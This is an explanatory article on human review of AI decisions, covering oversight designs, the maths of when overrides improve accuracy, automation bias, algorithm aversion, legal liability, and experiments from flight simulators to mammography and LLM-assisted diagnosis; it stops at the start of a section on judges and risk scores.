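# Bias, Inconsistency and Liability in Human Review of AI Decisions

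## What a human reviewer does and how review can go wrong

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system proposes before, while or after it takes effect. Courts, hospitals, banks, employers, welfare offices and armies all use some form of it. For example, a judge sees a risk score (a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as rearrest) before setting bail, and a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked. The reviewer, also called the overseer, has formal authority to confirm, change or reject the system's output.

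*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where someone must keep an automated system from doing unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, on the expectation that people will catch the systems' errors. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

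### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

An important difference between oversight arrangements is what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its classification on this difference. Where each decision needs approval, nothing goes out until the person signs off. Where the person monitors, the system's output takes effect unless they step in. Two screens can look almost identical even though one carries out the computer's suggestion only if the operator approves it and the other carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a short time. An inattentive operator causes a backlog at the approval screen but lets every error through at the veto screen.

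Slower monitoring, such as reading the logs once a week and adjusting the system, can improve later decisions but cannot correct earlier ones. Appeals can correct individual decisions, but only for people who complain. People wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, but those wrongly granted one almost never will, so an organisation that relies on appeals learns very little about benefits granted by mistake. People also need to know why they were refused before they can mount an appeal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls on organisations to explain automated decisions clearly enough for people to challenge them.

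According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers who approve each case tend to start rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and those who monitor decisions tend to become less vigilant over time. Supervisors who rely on targets and aggregate reports can oversee large numbers of decisions but tend to notice harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these approaches according to the stakes, and keeping individual approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people. It considers it impossible for people to approve every action of an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task.

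Review can also be nominal, meaning that a person signs off without the time, information or authority to change the result. This can happen even when the reviewer has authority on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

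Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four requirements for good review from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene; enough knowledge to see when intervention is necessary; self-control, which an exhausted or drunk reviewer lacks; and the intention to do the job properly. They then asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The evidence is qualitative and comes from four small groups, but it shows how quickly reviewers can run out of time if they have to check everything.

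### Predictions, recommendations and overrides

Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is done for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores each arrested person on the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines those scores with other information, including the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature.

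Two counties could therefore make opposite recommendations from the same score. A judge may fully believe the prediction and still depart from the recommendation because of a different tolerance for risk, so a departure does not necessarily mean that the judge misjudged the defendant.

A reviewer confirms a recommendation by letting it stand and overrides it by deciding differently. The distinction is less clear when the system gives only a score, because it is hard to say what would count as departing from a four on a six-point scale. Counting overrides therefore requires either a recommendation or an agreed threshold.

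Recommendations also put pressure on reviewers that information alone does not. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents an economic model of this pressure. It assumes that when a reviewer takes a risky option and it goes badly, the mistake feels worse if the system had recommended the safe option than if it had given no advice. In the model, reviewers therefore follow "safe" recommendations too often and fail to use information about the case that the system lacked. Reviewers who are certain of the answer are unaffected. The paper does not measure whether such mistakes feel worse, but they might, for example because the file would show that an official had released someone against written advice.

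### When overrides raise accuracy

For yes/no decisions, a short formula gives the condition under which review improves on the system alone. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *r* the share of cases in which the reviewer overrides it, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the system was wrong. Then

final accuracy = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, which adds *rq* to accuracy, while overriding a right one always produces a wrong answer, which subtracts *r*(1 − *q*). The net change is *r*(2*q* − 1), which is positive only when *q* is above one half. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses different notation to derive the same condition, that the person must override more wrong recommendations than right ones.

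Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right (*a* = 0.9), and a reviewer overrides 100 of its decisions (*r* = 0.1). If the reviewer picks those 100 at random, about 10 will be system errors (*q* = 0.1). The reviewer then corrects 10 wrong decisions but reverses 90 right ones, and accuracy drops to 82%. A skilled reviewer who overrides 70 wrong decisions and 30 right ones (*q* = 0.7) raises accuracy to 94%.

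However accurate the system is, a reviewer improves on it only if more than half of their overrides are correct. This gets harder as the system improves, because errors become rarer. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 90% accuracy, they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times. A 90% accurate system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, so a reviewer who overrides it in more than 200 cases must be wrong in more than half of them. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that no reviewer, however skilled, can beat the system while overriding it that often.

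A reviewer also needs more than skill at the job. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones. If the diagnoses are yes/no and the doctor's errors are independent of the tool's, the two will disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, with the tool wrong in 80 of those and the doctor wrong in 180. A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement will end up with 80% accuracy, the same as working alone. Review helps only if the doctor can identify the disagreements in which the doctor is more likely than the tool to be right.

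In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right in 75% of trials by design. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, fixing an error in 9.7% of all trials and creating one in 20.8%. The share of overrides that were correct, *q*, was therefore about 0.32, and final accuracy was about 64%, well below the 75% the AI would have scored alone. Random overriding at the same rate would have produced about 60%, so participants were not guessing. They overrode wrong advice 1.4 times as often as right advice, but the ratio had to be above three to improve on the AI's accuracy. The participants were ordinary car buyers, not professional appraisers, so the figures are weak evidence of how experts would do.

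The same experiment shows why a rise in accuracy need not mean better judgement. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. The fuller display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people overrode the AI less often, while *q* rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.34.

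Measuring *q* outside a laboratory is harder. Over a small number of cases, a reviewer can do well by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a system is right in seven of ten cases, a reviewer who overrides three of its recommendations at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the system. In some fields, the right answer is never known. If a judge detains a person whom the system would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Evidence about who was right therefore comes mostly from overrides towards release.

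### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy treats all errors alike, and most institutions do not. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble (a false positive) and releasing someone who goes on to offend (a false negative) are different harms, and Ben-Michael and colleagues give each its own cost. Applied to overrides, their approach changes the condition. An override now helps, on average, when

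*q* × (cost of the error it removes) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of the error it creates)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces to *q* above one half. Suppose instead that software reads scans, and that missing a disease is nine times as bad as ordering a needless test. A doctor who changes "clear" to "test further" then needs to be right more than one time in ten, while a doctor who changes "test further" to "clear" needs to be right more than nine times in ten. *q* therefore has to be calculated separately for each direction, because one overall figure would mix overrides that need very different levels of accuracy.

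A doctor's overrides can lower accuracy and still reduce total harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases and a 90% accurate system, suppose the doctor changes 100 "clear" results to "test further", and 30 of the changes are correct. Accuracy falls to 86%. If a missed disease counts as nine units of harm and a needless test as one, the doctor has prevented 270 units of harm by catching 30 diseases and added 70 through needless tests. On those values, the hospital should want this doctor. But the figure of nine is a judgement, and two reviewers who would choose different figures can agree on every probability for the same scan and still disagree about whether to override.

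### Bias and inconsistency

Suppose a system recommends detention for 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, whose cases are alike in every relevant way. The reviewer overrides the recommendation for 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, so 70 people in group A are detained and 80 in group B. Because the system made the same recommendation for everyone, this disparity, meaning a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups, came entirely from the overrides.

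Accuracy figures might not show that a reviewer gives only one group the benefit of the doubt. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations for each group, and 25 in each group are wrong because they would detain someone who should be released. In group A, the reviewer releases all 25 of those people, plus five who should have stayed in custody. In group B, the reviewer releases 20 of the 25 and leaves five in jail. Accuracy rises from 75% to 95% in both groups, but the remaining errors in group A are wrongful releases, while those in group B are wrongful detentions.

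A reviewer who made no mistakes would produce the same totals if the groups' cases differed and the system had been wrong about 30 people in A and 20 in B. A disparity is therefore a reason to look at the cases, but it does not prove bias by itself. Overrides can also shrink a disparity that the system's recommendations created.

Inconsistency is unjustified variation in decisions on like cases, between reviewers or by one reviewer over time. If two reviewers draw files at random from the same pile, and one overrides 10% of recommendations while the other overrides 40%, the result for at least 30 people in every 100 depends on which reviewer gets their file. This can happen even if neither reviewer favours any group. If the system is 90% accurate, the reviewer at 40% certainly lowers accuracy. Even after catching every error, that reviewer would have overturned 300 correct recommendations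 in 1,000, leaving only 70% of decisions correct. The other reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. A manager who looked only at the office average of 25% would miss the difference between them. If the stricter reviewer works in a district where most of one group lives, the inconsistency also creates an unintended disparity between groups.

Researchers use three names for the tendencies that push reviewers off course.

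- Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Psychologists established it in experiments that began with flight simulators.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where following it would give better results.
- Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prior view of a person or group, and rejecting it otherwise.

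A single bad decision is weak evidence of any of these problems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. These terms describe what a reviewer did without explaining why. A reviewer may accept wrong advice, for example, because they had no information showing it was wrong.

People may also reject good advice because they worry about how they come across, and this may explain some apparent distrust of machines. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which this concern reduced people's use of AI advice by 4.5 percentage points and their performance by 2.7. A rough calculation from those figures implies that they replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with answers of their own that were right about a quarter of the time.

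Selective adherence is the hardest to spot because a reviewer's overall override rate can look normal. Detecting it requires comparing overrides across groups. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, cites a sentencing study in which race, age, marital status and employment were among the factors that predicted departures from algorithmic advice. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, though the judges may also have had relevant information about those defendants that the algorithm lacked.

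### Who answers for a wrong decision

A reviewed decision involves up to three parties. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the overseer is the individual who reviews its output, usually as the deployer's employee or contractor. European law uses the term "provider" for roughly the developer's role. Baum and Laux explain that a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

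A hospital might buy software to read scans. If the software marks a scan as clear, a staff radiologist confirms the result, and a tumour goes untreated, several kinds of responsibility may follow, each with different tests.

Moral blame concerns what a person deserves, regardless of what a court decides. It normally requires that the person knew or should have known what was going wrong, and could have done something about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly says that oversight requires being able to trace the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. A radiologist with 15 seconds per scan hardly meets that standard. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The opposite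 worry is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

Negligence is the legal claim that someone's carelessness caused harm. The injured patient must generally show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and thereby caused the injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person in the same role, here a reasonably competent radiologist. A wrong answer is not negligent in itself, since careful people make mistakes. It is harder to say what a careful reviewer would do with AI advice, because following it and overriding it can both turn out badly, and people in each profession are still working out their usual practice.

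Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is usually liable too, and it is more likely to be able to pay damages. The rule often does not cover wrongs by independent contractors. The patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence, such as buying a tool without testing it or setting a quota that made real review impossible. That claim can succeed even if the radiologist did as well as anyone could have in the circumstances.

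Product liability applies mainly to the developer. It covers harm caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, and in many legal systems the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Legal systems have differed on whether software counts as a product. A developer may also argue in its defence that the radiologist was there to protect patients by catching such errors.

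Criminal liability is different because the state prosecutes and the result can be prison. Serious offences usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, or of gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary lapse. Many countries let prosecutors charge companies as well as people. But it is generally easier to prove what one overseer knew and ignored than to prove an organisation's state of mind, so prosecutors may focus on the overseer even where the deployer's choices made the mistake likely.

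## Experiments on over-trust and under-trust, from flight simulators to mammograms

### Missed events and wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

The best-known early experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also watching several gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the plane passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the matching button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The others had only the gauges and the map. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were always right, and warned the aided group that the aid was not always right.

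Each student faced 100 events over about an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong prompts on another six, where the instruments contradicted it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while the unaided students missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students also obeyed 65% of the wrong prompts (commission errors). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, adds that only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, while 23% obeyed every one.

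Even so, the aided students did better over the whole session. The averages in Skitka's report give this breakdown:

| Events | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught about 11 more events than unaided students when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones on the monitoring task, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the session as a whole. If the students had kept responding the same way, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, though, and one missed engine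 fire could matter more than a great many prompt button presses.

The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid was not why they obeyed it. To find the reason, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. With both readings in front of them, these students showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator more likely never looked at the gauges than looked and discounted them. The joystick kept them busy, and the aid offered a way to skip the checking.

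Professional pilots did something similar in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked the evidence may therefore be wrong, which makes it harder to work out later who was at fault.

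The student experiment shows that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have caught, because both groups faced the same unannounced events. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens at work. The students had minutes of practice and nothing at stake, which probably made them careless. But a real alarm system may go months without a failure, so its users get far less practice at catching failures than students who encountered a dozen in an hour.

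### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied under-trust. In the main task, participants used application data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants began with 15 practice cases. After each case, they saw the student's real result alongside their own prediction, the model's, or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to stake their bonus on their own predictions or on the model's.

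The model predicted more accurately than people in all five studies. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the business students, and 90% to 97% more in a task that involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Watching human predictions go wrong had no comparable effect, though those errors were larger. Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. These participants still chose the model less often than people who had never seen its predictions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

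Participants' confidence ratings help explain the choice. Before seeing any results, they had more confidence in the model than in the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it only to about the level of their confidence in the human, but most people who had equal confidence in both chose the human.

Participants in these studies had to decide, before seeing the cases, whether to use the model for all of them or none. A reviewer working one file at a time can accept the system's advice on some and reject it on others. The model's mistakes were also easy to notice, since its estimates missed the business students' true position by about 23 percentiles on average. A system that is nearly always right would give its users fewer reasons to abandon it, although Dietvorst and colleagues found the effect even where the model's error was half the human's.

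Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice, so someone who first guessed 140 pounds, heard "160" and settled on 150 would have moved 50% of the way. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. People also relied more on algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and who would find whom attractive. The team asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, and they expected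 people to prefer the human advice.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model fail either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People's preferences also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any feedback, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant but only 66% chose it over themselves, so part of the apparent distrust of machines is ordinary overconfidence.

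The advice about the man's weight was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it should have counted for much more than one person's hunch. Yet even the participants who showed the most "appreciation" for it moved their own guesses less than halfway toward it. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. These professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of the lay participants.

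The order of events is one plausible reason people obey a cockpit aid they know to be faulty but neglect excellent advice about a photograph. The student pilots had no answer of their own when the prompt appeared, and following it saved them effort. Logg's participants had already committed to a number, and following the advice meant admitting they had been wrong.

### What the right to adjust does

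Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave people the job that a human reviewer has, which neither of the other teams quite did. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each participant saw 20 short student profiles, with details such as race, family background, favourite subject and educational plans.

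Participants chose whether to receive each batch of recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the two were equally accurate on average, and picked recommendations that differed by no more than two percentiles. One group of 108 had to accept the chosen source's recommendations, while the other 184 participants could adjust them freely.

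People who had to accept the model's recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised this share by seven percentage points. Earlier work by Dietvorst's team also found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify it slightly, so this benefit of human review looks fairly solid. Participants who could adjust the recommendation were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

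However, their predictions were slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with the right to adjust and 17.4 without it. The difference is only about 3%, but a reviewer is usually meant to improve decisions. The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them all.

Sele and Chugunova found that participants adjusted recommendations with large errors (at least 26 percentiles off) less often, and by less, than the others. Participants adjusted 60% of the recommendations with large errors, compared with 64% of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the recommendations with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the rest by 11.3.

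The experiment does not directly show why people intervened least where the advice was worst, but its design suggests a reason. Participants saw the same profile that the model used and received no feedback. The model will be furthest off when a student does much better or worse than their profile suggests, and in those cases the profile will tend to mislead a human reviewer in the same direction. The recommendation then looks reasonable, so the reviewer leaves it alone.

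Changing a good recommendation can make it worse. Suppose a reviewer raises a prediction by 11 percentiles, and the student did do better than predicted. If the original prediction was 20 percentiles too low, the change reduces the error to nine. If it was only four too low, the new prediction is seven too high, which is worse than leaving it alone. An adjustment in the right direction still does harm if it is more than twice the size of the error.

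Participants also made smaller changes to the model's recommendations than to those from another person, although the numbers were nearly identical. This fits automation bias, but the difference was less than one percentile, and participants were equally likely to change a recommendation from either source. The larger problem was that they could not tell which recommendations needed changing.

A professional might do better, especially one who could interview the student or read a teacher's report. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and information could change the result, but they point out that in more complex systems the reviewer may have less information than the algorithm, which makes useful corrections even harder. Their experiment is therefore a fair model of a clerk who checks a score against the form that produced it, but it poorly represents a doctor who can examine the patient.

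### When the response depends on the person's group

Reviewers can also respond differently to the same advice depending on whom it concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave 554 online participants short profiles of real defendants and asked how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. Those who did made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the score's.

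The score also pushed participants' predictions up more strongly for Black defendants and down more strongly for white ones. As a made-up example, suppose that without the score, participants would put the risk at 40% for both a Black and a white defendant. If the score is 50%, they might raise their prediction to 46% for the Black defendant and 44% for the white one. If the score is 30%, they might lower it to 36% for the Black defendant and 34% for the white one. In both cases, the Black defendant's predicted risk is two points higher, even though the two defendants have the same score. An audit of the score alone would miss the real effect.

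Green and Chen's participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect real defendants. The result shows that human review can add bias to decisions based on a neutral-looking score. Studies of working judges, who have training, time pressure and reputations to protect, are better evidence of how large the effect is in court.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In an experiment with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in this sense. In another experiment, with 904 people, participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about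 the teacher's ethnic group. The effect was about the same whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

This suggests that selective adherence is ordinary prejudice in how people handle advice and is not specific to machines. An official who uses an algorithm to confirm a stereotype would probably use a colleague's opinion in the same way, so replacing the software would leave the problem in place.

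The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest that a scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Shortly before the experiment, the public had learned that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. This explanation is reasonable, but civil servants who had followed the scandal may instead have guessed what the survey was about and answered carefully. Responses to a hypothetical case cannot show whether officials have changed their habits or just know how they ought to answer, or how long any change will last.

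### Radiologists and doctors who receive wrong advice

These problems extend beyond students and online volunteers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

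Wrong suggestions had a very large effect. The table gives the accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues report. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. The last column is an estimate of what the accuracy rates imply for the 40 test images.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 images |
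|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions alone were right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. By this estimate, the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced group gained only about one point by using its own judgement. Every group rejected some good suggestions and accepted many bad ones. Experience made a large difference only when the AI was wrong. But there were only five very experienced readers, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

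The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is the difference between their scores on images with a right suggestion and images with a wrong one. Right suggestions presumably helped, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. It does not show that these readers would have scored 80% on the 12 difficult cases if they had worked alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with a strong internal design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and the 10 correct suggestions at the start served to build trust in it. It was then wrong in almost a third of the test cases. A hospital would probably notice a product that failed that often, and radiologists might stop relying on it. The experiment measures what happens when an apparently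 good system is wrong, but not how often that occurs in a normal week.

Other evidence suggests that the radiologists were doing what the students in the simulator did. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly marked cancer cases as clear, readers caught 39% of the cancers, down from 71%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time.

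Most of these experiments involved tools that give a category or a score. Doctors now also consult general-purpose language models, which can supply a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

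Doctors who had the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who had the flawed ones. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. If the inserted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they reduced the accuracy of the leading diagnosis in those cases by about twice the average, or nearly 29 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

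GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how doctors responded to them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. This trial cannot show whether they are, or whether the training helped, since every participant had received it. Doctors with real patients can also order another test or wait a day, which they cannot do with a written case.

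Doctors can also get too little from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well by itself. Expertise seems to affect both kinds of mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models clearly helped less experienced doctors but did not improve specialists' results. When the model's output was biased, most of the benefit disappeared. Less experienced doctors may therefore have the most to gain from AI advice and also be the least able to tell when it is bad.

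Evidence from working clinics is less alarming so far, but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial with real patients in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers could barely tell the two apart and concluded that the doctors were not simply copying the AI's assessments, which is reassuring about routine use. But the trial could not measure how many errors the doctors would have caught, because no one planted errors in the chatbot's output, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow that with real patients. Laboratory studies can measure this, but in an artificial setting.

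### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid would reduce errors, using another 144 students in the flight simulator. Some were told that they could verify the aid's prompts against the instruments, some that they must, and some received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students told only that they could check obeyed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong prompts. Those told they must check obeyed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. The explanation reduced the average to 2.59, still more than 40% of the wrong prompts. None of the training reduced omission errors.

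That difference makes sense, because a wrong prompt at least gives the user a chance to remember the training and look at the gauges. When an aid stays silent, nothing reminds the user to check, so they have to keep watching everything as if the aid did not exist. A reviewer who sees only the cases that a system flags cannot catch the ones it failed to flag, however carefully they review.

Skitka also added the word "Verify" to the prompts for half the participants, with no measurable effect. Having a second crew member share responsibility for watching the instruments didn't help either. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them, but real colleagues have other work too. A rule that two people must sign off an AI decision may therefore add less protection than it appears to, especially if each assumes the other has checked.

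The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help. Mosier and colleagues tested this with professional pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. It gives little support to the idea that threatening reviewers with blame will make them more careful.

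RSNA also lists the idea of showing users how confident the system is in each answer. A trial led by Lahore University of Management Sciences is testing a version of this on doctors who use ChatGPT-5.1. DecenTrialz's listing of the trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a display that combines the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial was planned for 50 participants and was still recruiting in March 2026. If the signal shows high confidence in a wrong answer, it could make doctors less likely to check that answer.

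Another approach is to make reviewers form their own judgement before they see the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, with two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Some saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others afterwards. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it first. This is consistent with automation bias coming largely from a failure to examine the evidence, because people who have to answer first must examine it. However, the cases were simulated, and participants could not skip the initial judgement, whereas a busy reviewer could enter a quick guess just to see the AI's answer.

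Judging first can also lead reviewers to underuse good advice. All the participants whose weight on advice Logg and colleagues measured had first given their own estimate, and even the most receptive groups typically moved no more than halfway towards good advice. If someone moves 45% of the way towards advice that is exactly right, 55% of their original error remains. If they were right and the advice was wrong, they take on 45% of the advice's error. Because attachment to a first answer limits the influence of both good and bad advice, asking reviewers to judge first could prevent some of the worst mistakes while making the average decision worse if the system is much more accurate than they are.

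## Judges who receive risk scores

In American criminal courts, risk scores mostly inform two decisions. At a bail hearing soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. At sentencing, a judge chooses the punishment for a convicted person. The judge can ignore the score in both decisions.

### How a score reaches the judge

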